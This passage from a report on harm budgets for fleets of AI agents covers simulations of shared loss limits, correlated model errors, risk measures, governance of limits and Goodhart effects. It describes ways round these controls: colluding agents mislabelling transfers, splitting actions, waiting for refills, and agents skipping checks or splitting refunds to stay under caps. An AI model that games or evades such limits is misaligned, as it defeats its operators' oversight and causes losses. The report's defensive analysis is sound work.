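Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the 50 agents over 1,000 time steps. In an ordinary step, each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing an order. A price alert raises this to 1 in 20 for 50 steps. These settings produce about 24 orders in ordinary steps and 125 during the alert, with a median price of around $15,000. The simulation counts the unrecoverable part of every order as a loss, as if the firm had to undo each one.

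The simulation ran 300 times with individual limits only and 300 times with a shared limit of $250,000. The loss exceeded the tolerance in every run with individual limits only and in none with the shared limit, which puts the true rate of exceeding it under the shared limit below about 1.3% with 95% confidence. Further runs varied the number of agents while keeping the tolerance at $250,000.

| Agents | Average loss with individual limits | Average loss with the shared limit |
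|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 200 | 9.7 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 1,000 | 48 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |

The 48-fold figure depends on holding the loss tolerance fixed. A firm with 1,000 purchasing agents is probably larger than one with 50. If it could tolerate 20 times the loss, the overshoot would still be about 2.4-fold.

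The 0.48 comes from how the system sets charges. A full ledger of $250,000 covers $250,000 ÷ 0.52 ≈ $481,000 of orders. The firm loses a quarter of that on average, or about $120,000, which is 0.48 of the tolerance. The ledger charges every order as if it will turn out badly, but independent orders rarely all do. For 32 orders of $15,000 each, the total loss would stay below about $140,000 in 19 cases out of 20.

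A shared limit was also better than stopping the agents after the damage. With a circuit breaker that halted every agent once actual losses reached the tolerance, final losses were 1.03 times the tolerance if losses appeared instantly and 2.2 times if they appeared 50 steps late.

Pricing by residual loss also let the agents complete orders worth 1.8 times as much as under a shared cap on face value, on a mix of refundable and final orders. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the order types were more alike.

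### Blocked work and wrong prices

The shared limit let through all the ordinary orders before the alert but only 14% of those during it. The basic rule accepts whichever orders come first, so the accepted orders weren't necessarily the most valuable. Once those orders had used up the limit, the agents couldn't place even ordinary orders until the next refill.

A larger limit blocks less work but is less safe. The loss exceeded the tolerance more often once the limit was above 1.5 times the tolerance. At twice the tolerance, the loss exceeded it in 33% of runs, because a full ledger then has an average loss of 0.96 times the tolerance, so a loss slightly above average is enough to exceed it.

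Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the limit, and the loss then exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When charges were four times too high, the agents completed only 5% of the proposed orders by value. A firm would notice that mistake quickly because people would complain about blocked orders, but nobody would complain about charges that were too low until the losses appeared.

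Mislabelling caused more overshoots than halving the charges. When colluding agents labelled final transfers as refundable, $1.0 million got through, and the loss exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The design is meant to prevent this by taking the action type from the tool's registered specification, so the protection depends on the registry's accuracy.

An attacker can also wait for refills. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler spread a campaign over three periods and refilled the budget each time, 72% of it got through. They also tried a single ledger across all three periods, limited to 1.5 times the tolerance, but it either shut down ordinary work or made no difference. The yearly limit suggested in the last section could have the same problem if the firm sizes it badly.

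### When losses share a cause

Charges that are correct on ordinary days can be too low on a bad one. In another test, the price alert also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if every buyer tried to return the same parts at once. An order placed during the alert lost 75% of its value on average, but the ledger still charged 52%. The loss exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the ledger showed everything within the limit. The average loss from a full ledger exceeds $250,000 once slightly more than half the orders, by value, come from the alert.

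Raising the charges when the alert begins would fix this, but only if the system reacts almost instantly. With a delay of five steps, the loss still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs. A delay of ten steps was no better than not reacting, because most of the available budget was gone by then.

#### Evidence from agent traces

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also checked whether real agents react alike to a shared trigger. They analysed 38,452 published runs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers. In τ-bench, they treated repeated runs of the same task as a fleet. The outside action an agent took, such as a refund or a deletion, depended far more on the task than on the agent. In AgentDojo, they grouped runs in which agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction. On average, agents took the same outside action in 84% of a group's runs, and the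 lowest figure for any group was 48%.

The τ-bench result is unsurprising, because two agents given a task that calls for a refund will both tend to issue one. The AgentDojo result is more informative, since the agents had different tasks. But the runs were separate tests rather than the work of a fleet in one firm. The researchers also identified outside actions from a fixed list of words such as "pay" and "send". Finally, the traces can't show whether losses become harder to recover when agents act together, the effect that caused the overshoots in 59% of the simulated runs.

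#### Agents that make the same mistakes

Adding more agents doesn't average out mistakes that they have in common. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for this. If N agents have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding more agents averages out the independent variation in their losses, but not the variation they share. Suppose each of 50 agents has a weekly loss with a standard deviation of $10,000. The standard deviation of the total is about $71,000 if the losses are independent, and about $172,000 if the correlation between any two agents' losses is only 0.1.

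Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and compared the parts of their decisions that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. Averaging across more models would not reduce the variance in those parts below about half that of a single model. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. These results are a reason not to assume that agents from three developers will make independent mistakes, though seven models are a small sample.

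*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so even two unrelated forecasts will both be too high when an event doesn't happen.

Acting alike can also be useful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced random traders. But when every model read the same false commentary, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

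Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, estimate how sharing a model could affect the size of a limit. In their simulation, covering a single agent's recoverable losses with 99% confidence takes $2,245. A fleet of 256 independent agents needs $153 each, or about $39,000 in total, because the agents rarely have large losses at the same time. If all 256 use the same base model, they need $782 each, or about $200,000 in total. The fivefold difference shows how far off a limit could be if a firm wrongly assumed that its agents fail independently, but the parameters are illustrative, so it is not an estimate for any real fleet.

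### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

In finance, a quantile of loss is called value-at-risk. Adding up each agent's value-at-risk can understate the group's, even when the losses have no shared cause. Suppose two agents each have a 4% chance of losing $10,000 in a week. The table gives the probability of each total loss.

| Loss in the week | One agent | Two independent agents | Two agents that always fail together |
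|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 96% | 92.16% | 96% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 7.68% | 0% |
| $20,000 | 0% | 0.16% | 4% |

Each agent loses nothing in 96% of weeks, so its 95% value-at-risk is zero, and a ledger that used this amount would charge nothing for either agent. But two independent agents both avoid losses in only 92.16% of weeks, so their joint value-at-risk is $10,000. With 50 independent agents, the ledger would still show zero, despite an 87% chance of at least one loss in a given week.

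Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For one agent, these are the 4% of weeks with a $10,000 loss and another 1% with no loss, so the average is 0.04 × $10,000 ÷ 0.05 = $8,000.

| Measure at 95% | One agent | Two charges added together | Two independent agents | Two agents that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall | $8,000 | $16,000 | $10,320 | $16,000 |

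The two expected shortfalls add up to $16,000, which is enough in both situations. Value-at-risk is lower for the agents that always fail together, so it ranks the two situations in the wrong order.

*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) proves that the expected shortfall of a total is never more than the sum of the expected shortfalls of its parts. In one of the paper's examples, two bonds never default together. Each has a value-at-risk of 8.9, but the value-at-risk of the pair is 27.8. The expected shortfall is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair.

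The error can be much larger when there are many losses. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) considers 1,000 borrowers who each have a 1% chance of default, with correlations below 0.1. At the 99.9% level, the worst possible value-at-risk is 50 times the figure calculated by assuming that no once-in-a-thousand-years event has yet occurred.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that value-at-risk has this weakness. They chose it because operators know it and it is easy to simulate, and their ledger would also work with expected shortfall. But changing the measure wouldn't by itself have prevented the overshoots when recovery collapsed. An order's expected shortfall, calculated from ordinary days, is about 59% of its price, but the orders during the alert lost 75%. The firm would also have to include days like these in the data it uses to calculate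 the charges.

Expected shortfall can also show that a limit alone isn't enough. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, more review and better recovery brought the 99% value-at-risk below a limit of $2,500. The expected shortfall stayed above the limit because the agent could still, in rare cases, make an irreversible transfer of about $80,000. They conclude that the firm has to make such transfers impossible.

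### What the study did not test

The prices in the purchasing study were part of the simulation, so the study doesn't show whether a firm could learn accurate prices from its own records. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also left out refunds, which probably made the budget look more restrictive than it would be with them.

They tested only a limit in money, although their design also allows separate limits. With three kinds of harm and three nested ledgers, each action would have to pass nine checks. Nobody has measured how often an action would fail one check but pass the other eight.

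They tested the ledger's speed separately, on one computer and without saving anything to disk. Reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 millionths of a second. A ledger that has to survive a crash or serve several data centres would be slower, and they didn't test what happens when the connection between data centres fails.

In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give each group of agents credits that no other group can use. Before an action, the group reserves some of its credits. The reservation has a maximum charge and a key that identifies the action, so a repeated message doesn't count as a new action. In their evaluation, the total stayed within the budget despite crashes, retries, lost connections and late completions.

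### Ways to divide a limit

The simplest division gives every agent an equal share. If 50 agents split $250,000, each gets $5,000. A typical $15,000 order uses $7,800 of budget, so no agent could place one, although the firm's full $250,000 would cover 32. Equal shares suit agents that do many small, similar jobs, and they keep working when agents can't reach a central ledger.

Agents can have unequal shares of the limit. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) proposes a way to attribute a portfolio's expected shortfall to its parts. For a fleet, an agent's part would be its average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes for the whole fleet. If two agents have the same average loss overall, the one that loses money mainly when the others do has the larger part. The firm could then allow that agent fewer orders.

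Nested shares divide the limit among workflows first. With $50,000 each, five workflows could each place six typical orders, and a faulty workflow couldn't use up the others' shares. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a rogue workflow, the other workflow completed 48% of its work under a single ledger and 89% when they added a workflow limit of 60% of the total.

Agents that hand work to other agents can divide a limit in the same way. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires the parent's own use plus the budgets of all its children to stay within the parent's budget, and checks this before any agent starts. The software also has to reject negative amounts. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a system that splits budgets for tokens, tool calls and dollars, accepted them, so a parent could increase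 its own budget by giving a child a negative one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) is closer to a consequence budget because it sets a separate ceiling on irreversible effects, and that ceiling can only decrease as agents pass work down the chain.

The shares can also add up to more than the whole limit. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a service with 10,000 processors whose four largest customers have limits that total 13,000, on the assumption that they won't all need their full amount at once. But purchasing agents would all need their full amount at once after a price alert. Shares that total more than the limit are therefore safe only if the organisation's ledger also checks every action. For example, two workflows may each have 60% of the limit as long as the ledger stops them when their combined use reaches 100%.

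In a common pool, no agent has a reserved share, so any agent can use whatever is left. This avoids setting aside money for agents that don't need it, but one hijacked agent can take nearly everything. In the simulation, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, and $459,000 got through the shared limit regardless of how small the pieces were. At the usual charge of 52%, that amount would use about 95% of the limit. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget cut the attacker's total to $200,000, even with 40 agents working together.

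A reserve is an amount that only an approver can release. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a reserve added on top of the ordinary limit. Allowing up to 50 extra approved actions per period restored 93% of the work after the price alert and added $75,000 of exposure. A firm that doesn't want to accept more risk can take the reserve out of the ordinary limit instead.

The firm can combine these divisions. Suppose it puts $200,000 in a common pool, holds $50,000 in reserve and lets no agent use more than $12,500 of the pool. During the alert, 25 agents can each place one $15,000 order, and a person can choose six more from those still waiting. No agent, hijacked or honest, can order more than about $24,000 of parts from the pool, so larger orders have to wait for a person even on a quiet day.

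## Decide who sets the limits

The web shop's directors might approve a limit of $5,000 a week on total harm without realizing that the exchange rates also determine how much harm the agent may do. At $0.25 a user-minute, the limit allows 20,000 user-minutes of outage. If the engineers who maintain the exchange rates later lower that rate to $0.10, the agent may cause 50,000 user-minutes of outage, two and a half times as much, even though the directors' limit is still $5,000.

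Different people can decide a budget's units, exchange rates, limit and exceptions. A mistake or bias in one of these decisions can undo careful work on the others. For example, a limit of 30 deletions protects little if the team counts delete commands instead of deleted workloads. Similarly, a manager who approves an extra $5,000 every week has doubled a $5,000 weekly limit.

### What each candidate knows and gains

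Seven parties could plausibly make some of these decisions. The table is a judgement based on each party's position, and individual boards or insurers will differ.

| Candidate | What they know | What they gain from a loose limit | Harms they may ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | What the firm could survive, and its aims | Higher profits | Small, frequent harms, and losses that never reach the accounts |
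| Risk staff | Past losses, and the total across teams | Very little | The cost of useful work that a tight limit blocks |
| Engineering team | How actions fail and whether anyone can undo them | Fewer interruptions | Legal and reputational harm |
| User giving the task | What the task is for and how much it needs | A finished task | Harm to colleagues, and what other users' agents are doing |
| Agent's developer | How the same model has failed elsewhere | More use and more sales | Losses that its contract leaves with the customer |
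| Insurer | Claims from many firms | More customers, until the claims arrive | Losses the policy doesn't cover |
| Regulator | Incidents across an industry | Fewer complaints from the industry | Harms too small or too new for anyone to report |

The people who best understand an action often want it to go ahead. Risk staff are biased toward blocking it, since they may get the blame for a leak but no credit for the emails the agent sent.

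A firm can use biased parties safely if each sets a limit on the same ledger and the agent has to stay within the lowest. If the board allows $5,000 a week, the risk staff allow $3,000 for this agent, and a user allows $200 for one task, the agent gets $200 for that task. RATION takes some of its limits from the user's request, and under this arrangement a user could lower the firm's limit but never raise it. But the most cautious party always wins, so somebody has to be able to challenge a limit that is too tight. The arrangement also doesn't protect the units or exchange rates, which all the limits share.

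### The Census Bureau's choice of epsilon

For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau had to set a limit on privacy loss, which it measured in epsilon, the unit described earlier. States use the census counts to redraw electoral districts, so they want accurate figures for small areas. But the Bureau must keep people's answers confidential, and the noise it adds to protect them makes the figures less accurate.

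One committee made most of the decisions. The Census Bureau's *2010 Demonstration Data Products* (2019) records that the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee had told the census programme to use differential privacy, and would manage the total privacy loss itself. The committee's members were all senior career executives, according to the Bureau's *New DAS Phase*. The committee also decided which statistics the Bureau would publish without noise, and the Bureau's *Invariants Set for 2020 Census Data Products* calls these invariants.

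The Bureau published trial versions of the data, and the budget rose over time. The last column gives e^ε for the total, which is roughly the largest factor by which one person's data could change the likelihood of a result.

| Data | ε for people | ε for housing | Total ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four trial sets, 2019–2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Trial set of April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 200,000 |
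| Final choice, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 330 million |

These factors are worst-case upper limits, and most people's actual loss is probably far smaller. But a limit of 330 million guarantees very little by itself.

The first increase followed more than 600 experimental runs. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) explains that the earlier trial sets had used a much lower budget than the Bureau expected for the final data, so outside pressure doesn't account for the whole rise.

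The second increase came after census data users had studied the April trial. The Census Bureau (2021) lists five groups of comments that it acted on, all asking for more accurate or less biased figures. They concerned tribal areas, bias between large and small places, race and ethnicity, small localities, and housing occupancy. The committee refused a request for nearly perfect figures for individual blocks because that would have undermined the protection.

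The result drew objections from both sides. News Center Maine quotes Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, as saying that the inventors of differential privacy "regard such a high epsilon as pointless". Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method at all, arguing that it would make the numbers inaccurate, but a three-judge panel declined to block it.

The public also had trouble judging the decision. After the committee chose the budget on 8 June, people asked for a way to see how it would affect accuracy. The Census Bureau announced the figures on 1 July in its *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*.

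A firm that asks for comments on its agent's limit should expect to hear more about blocked orders than about prevented harm. The sales team can list the orders the limit blocked, but the customers whose records might leak don't know the firm is asking, and nobody can list the leaks it prevented. The firm therefore has to assign someone to gather evidence about harm, and publish the consequences of a proposed limit before deciding on it.

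### SEC Rule 15c3-5

In American stock market regulation, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have software check each order against limits before it reaches the market. The regulator specifies who must control those limits, and each broker chooses the numbers.

The rule arose because some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not see them before they reached the exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains that some brokers ran no checks at all, a practice known as naked access, and others relied on their customers' assurances. In the SEC's example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

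The SEC was also concerned about the wider market. It proposed the rule in January 2010. On 6 May, prices fell by more than 5% within minutes before recovering. The SEC cited that day as an example of how quickly a shock can spread, but did not blame it on naked access.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to set credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for itself, and to reject any order that would exceed them. It must also reject orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may hand certain legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows more about the person trading, but it can't hand over the financial thresholds, and it remains responsible for all the controls. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify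 that they comply.

Under the same principle, the organisation that has to answer for an agent's actions would control the agent's limit. Like the hedge fund, the user who wants the task done and the company that sold the agent can supply information, but the organisation shouldn't accept their assurance that a limit exists.

Brokers have still weakened their limits. FINRA oversees American brokers, and its *Market Access Rule* describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds or didn't make sure temporary changes were reversed. Others relied on a vendor's tools without understanding them, or let a trading venue set the financial thresholds by itself. A firm that accepts the default limit in its agent software does much the same. Exceptions to a limit should expire automatically, because people forget to remove them.

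A limit can have a clear owner and still fail. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, and Knight Capital's failure came about a year later, when the limits it controlled didn't stop the trading.

### How agent designs divide the decisions

Parkinson and colleagues divide control between an agent's owner and the organisation's security staff. The owner chooses what access the agent always has and the most it may ask for. The security staff forbid certain combinations of access, and the owner can't override them. When the budget runs out, the owner gets one combined request instead of a series of prompts. If the agent keeps needing the same extra access, the owner can make it permanent.

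The owner therefore controls both the ordinary allowance and the exceptions, but also wants the work finished. The ceiling limits the damage from this conflict of interest. But Parkinson and colleagues assume that owners mean well, even if they make mistakes, and don't address misuse by the people who set the ceilings and prices. In a firm, those people may be under pressure to approve a popular agent.

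Chen's design makes it harder to loosen a limit quietly. The cap that separates small payments from large ones is a public term of the contract, and the system records it in a log that nobody can alter, so an operator has to change the contract openly to raise the cap. Chen leaves the problem of operators who try to game the system to a separate paper. Neither design comes with a test of whether its division of control leads to better limits.

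### Insurers

An insurer has its own money at stake and sees losses at many firms, so it seems well placed to set a limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers can act as gatekeepers, because companies often need insurance to do business and an insurer can refuse to cover those that don't meet a minimum safety standard. Insurers and staff of a company that underwrites AI risks helped write the report, and they would benefit if this market grew.

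Insurers may not know enough yet to set the limits. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a survey of businesses, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, but the gap suggests that some underwriters are too optimistic.

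#### What policies cover

Most of the risk from agents currently falls under older policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent coverage. But since January 2026, standard forms have allowed American insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers have filed their own exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved over 80% of these forms. The standard definition covers any trained system that can create content, so the exclusion applies equally to an agent that moves money and a chatbot that writes slogans.

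*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusion regimes. It finds that the new exclusions make policies clearer mainly by removing cover. A firm that once assumed its liability policy would pay for an agent's mistake may now have to buy separate insurance.

Separate AI policies offer limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much. They also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, because three companies supply over 80% of the business market and one defect could trigger claims from thousands of customers. This exclusion would leave firms without cover for the shared failures that are most dangerous for a fleet of agents. It would also cause disputes, since without detailed logs nobody may be able to tell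 whether the model or the firm's own settings caused a loss.

#### A coverage limit is not a harm limit

The $50 million is the most the insurer will pay, and the agent can do far more harm than that. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give the usual formula for a claim. If S is the loss, D the deductible that the customer pays first, and C the coverage limit, then, before any further share that the customer agrees to bear,

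claim = min(max(S − D, 0), C)

With an invented deductible of $10,000 and a coverage limit of $1 million, the loss is divided like this:

| Loss | Insurer pays | Left with the firm or its victims |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| $500,000 | $490,000 | $10,000 |
| $20 million | $1 million | $19 million |

The insurer has no financial reason to prevent the first loss and little reason to care whether the third is $20 million or $200 million.

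This matters because Xu and colleagues propose that the insurer's estimates should also determine when a person reviews an action. Their rule calls for a review when it would reduce the expected claim by more than the review costs. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $20 million loss, and a $150 review would certainly prevent it. The review would reduce the insurer's expected claim by only $100, so the rule would let the action go ahead without one, even though a review would reduce the total expected loss by $2,000. A firm that adopts the rule should use the full loss instead of the claim.

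Xu and colleagues price each episode separately, based on the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions. On simulated customers, this reduced the average pricing error to $569, from $17,700 when everyone was charged the same. Under the uniform price, customers with low exposure overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode. But accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only changes who pays. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, using the same estimates to trigger reviews cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. This required reviews in 18.8% of episodes.

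The dollar losses in these tests came from scenarios because there is no record yet of settled claims for AI agents. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 labels unchanged, which supports the classification but not the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues also limit the method to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and comparable past work. They say open-ended agents should wait for narrower roles, explicit caps or public governance, so an insurer couldn't use this method to set a limit for a general assistant.

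#### An underwriter for each transaction

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes involving an underwriter before an agent handles a customer's money. The underwriter approves or rejects the job, sets a premium, and may require the agent's provider to put up collateral. In one example, a customer wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars, and the underwriter asks for a $0.20 premium and $1 of collateral. If the customer declines the premium or the provider refuses the collateral, the customer can still override the decision and bear the whole risk.

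Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. In the first two rows below, the underwriter estimates the risk perfectly. In the last row, the underwriter mistakes every bad job for a good one.

| Underwriter | Jobs for which customers chose cover | Underwriter's final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Premium equal to expected loss | 44.6% | −$1,412 |
| Premium 10% above expected loss | Lower | $3,419 |
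| Premium equal to expected loss, all bad jobs missed | 82.0% | −$67,483 |

In the simulation, the worst underwriter was the most popular because its cover looked cheap. Customers were well protected, but a real insurer would have stopped paying once it ran out of money. An insurer that competes on price can be too lenient for a while, so its willingness to cover an agent doesn't prove that the agent's limit is safe.

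The underwriter also struggles with harms that lack a price. Hua and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to measure privacy harm, defamation or psychological harm in money. The blog post about Scott Shambaugh would be hard to insure against on these terms, and he wasn't a party to any transaction. An insurer is therefore better suited to lowering a firm's limit on financial losses than to choosing limits for every kind of harm.

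### People outside the firm

A firm's risk appetite covers the losses it expects to bear. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost other people $100,000 a year, but the firm compensates them for only a fifth of that. The firm records a loss of $20,000. If its risk appetite is $50,000, the agent appears to be well within budget, though the harm is twice the appetite.

Liability law can make the firm pay for the other $80,000. It works best when a few identifiable people suffer large losses and can prove the cause, but hardly anyone will sue over $20, so it works badly for small losses spread over many people. Contracts can also block claims. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for the consequences of a failure, which leaves users with the loss. And a firm with $2 million in assets can't pay for $50 million of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit makes it consider only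 4% of the harm. Compulsory insurance would help, but only for harm the policy covers and only up to its limit.

Regulation can impose a limit whether or not the firm would ever have to pay. Impact tolerances, for example, take account of harm to a bank's customers. But regulators usually respond to harms they have already seen, and they take time to act. Eighteen months passed between the SEC's proposal and the date by which brokers had to comply. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so a rule for agents that took as long could be four doublings out of date when it came into force. A rule about who controls the limit, like the SEC's, goes out of date more slowly than one that fixes the number.

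Consultation can reveal harms that don't appear in any accounts, such as a patient's fear that an employer will see a diagnosis. But the people who take part may not be the people at risk. The Census Bureau heard from well-organised users of its data, while most of the people whose answers were at risk had no reason to follow the argument. Some victims can't be consulted because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Shambaugh, for example, had no connection with the agent's operator until the agent proposed a change to his project.

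A firm can reduce this bias by choosing customers at random and paying them for their time, instead of inviting comments. It should ask about specific incidents, such as whether one misdirected medical file is worse than a day without appointments. One employee should be assigned to argue for people outside the firm, with the right to take a disputed limit to the board. The ledger should also charge outsiders' losses in full, whether or not the firm expects to pay them. In the example, the agent's charges would then come to $100,000, and the board would have to decide openly whether to accept that much harm to others.

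### Assign the decisions

The division below would suit a medium-sized firm. In a very small one, one person may have to make several of these decisions, but whoever wants an action to go ahead still shouldn't approve an exception for it. An insurer or regulator can lower any limit but can't raise one above what the board has approved.

| Decision | Owner | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Engineering team, with the agreement of risk staff | Past incidents, showing that worse ones get larger charges |
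| Exchange rates for the firm's own losses | Risk staff | Loss records, and the rates at which a decision would change |
| Exchange rates or separate limits for harm to outsiders | Board, after consultation | Views of people chosen at random, legal duties, and estimates of harm nobody compensates |
| Total limit | Board | Losses the firm could survive, and examples of incidents the limit would allow |
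| Each agent's share | Risk staff, with advice from the engineering team | Several weeks of supervised work by that agent |
| Lower limit for one task | User | The request itself |
| Exceptions | A named manager outside the team that wants the action | Reason, amount, automatic expiry date, and a later check of the result |
| Changes to any of these | The original owner, with notice to the board | What the old and new versions would each have allowed in the past month |

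## Check that the budget still measures harm

Even if a firm assigns all of these decisions well, it may find a year later that its agent's charges no longer match the damage. The charge is only an estimate of harm. Once a limit depends on it, people and agents have a reason to choose actions with low charges, even if the actual harm is high.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when somebody uses it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

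### Four ways a charge and the harm come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and all of them can affect a consequence budget.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because every estimate contains some error. Suppose the web shop's agent can settle a complaint in ten ways, each with an expected harm of $100, and the charges have independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $30. If the agent always picks the lowest charge, it will use about $54 of budget each time, because it will tend to pick options whose charges happen to be too low. A $5,000 limit then allows about 93 actions and $9,300 of expected harm, even though nobody has cheated.

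*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, suggests that this variant is the easiest to handle because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. If the shop knows that the ten options are about equally harmful, it should charge about $100 for each, regardless of the individual estimates.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure on the measure leads to conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. The shop may have set its refund charges using weeks with about 100 refunds. If users of a bargain-hunting forum learn that the agent refunds anyone who complains, the shop may receive thousands of dishonest claims, and the old fraud rate will no longer apply. The change can be abrupt, so it is harder to anticipate than ordinary error.

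How much harm the errors can do depends partly on their distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors have a weak effect. But if very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, then among the options with the best scores, a better score can go with a worse result. Some security incidents cause enormous losses, so a firm shouldn't assume that its charging errors are normally distributed.

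Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody changes the measure without changing what causes the harm. In the shop's logs, weeks with many tool calls might also have large losses. If difficult cases cause both, a cap on tool calls won't make the cases easier. It could even increase the losses, because looking up an order before refunding it takes a tool call, and the agent might skip that step to stay under the cap.

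In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of colonial India, where British officials supposedly paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. At the shop, a customer who learns that refunds under $500 need no approval can ask for three of them.

### Tell gaming from honest drift

An agent can get around a budget without meaning to defeat it. If its task is to satisfy a customer and the system refuses a $1,500 refund, trying smaller refunds is an obvious next step. The operator (the person or firm running the agent) has a clearer motive, because lower charges against the budget mean fewer interruptions. An attacker wants to do as much as possible before the limit stops the agent.

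A budget can stop measuring harm accurately even when nobody is gaming it. The $1,000 parts order from earlier has an expected loss of $10.50. If the supplier raises its return fee from 10% to 40%, the expected loss rises to $27, but the ledger still charges $10.50 until somebody updates it.

A new price corrects drift, but it only gives a determined operator a new number to work around. The shop can often tell drift from deliberate workarounds by changing the rule. If many refunds are just under $500 and the shop lowers its threshold to $300, the cluster should move to just under $300 if people or agents were adjusting refunds to fit, but it will stay where it is if it came from a popular product that sells for $499.

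### Splitting an action

Suppose the shop doesn't want small refunds to use up the budget, so it ignores the first $500 of each refund and counts the rest in full. The table compares this rule with three alternatives.

| Rule | Charge for one $1,500 refund | Charge for three $500 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 of each refund free | $1,000 | $0 |
| First $500 a week for each customer free | $1,000 | $1,000 |
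| Every dollar charged | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Flat $500 for each refund | $500 | $1,500 |

Under the first rule, splitting the refund removes the whole charge. The flat rule instead rewards combining several refunds into one. If the shop sets the charge for each refund separately, only a charge proportional to the amount removes both incentives.

#### The no-splitting result

The second rule in the table keeps the free allowance but applies it to a running total. Chen proves that this approach works in general. Let E be the total exposure so far within an underwriting boundary, which might cover one company's refunds in one currency over a rolling week. Let Φ(E) be the total charge for that exposure. An action that adds x to the exposure then has a charge of

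Φ(E + x) − Φ(E)

When the ledger adds up the charges for several actions, the middle terms cancel, leaving Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, so the number of pieces doesn't affect the total. In the example, Φ is the amount by which a customer's weekly refunds exceed $500. The three refunds are charged $0, $500 and $500, for the same total of $1,000.

The proof is short, but its conditions are demanding. The system must observe the exposure, attribute it to the right boundary and update the total before it prices the next action. The total must also capture everything about earlier actions in the boundary that affects the loss, which can fail when the order of actions matters. Suppose a fraudster persuades an agent to change a supplier's bank details. The exposure is the same whether the agent pays the supplier's invoice before or after the change, but the money goes to the fraudster only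 if it pays after.

Opening a new session, renaming the action or using another agent must not reset the relevant history. Chen says simple boundary designs fail this condition by default.

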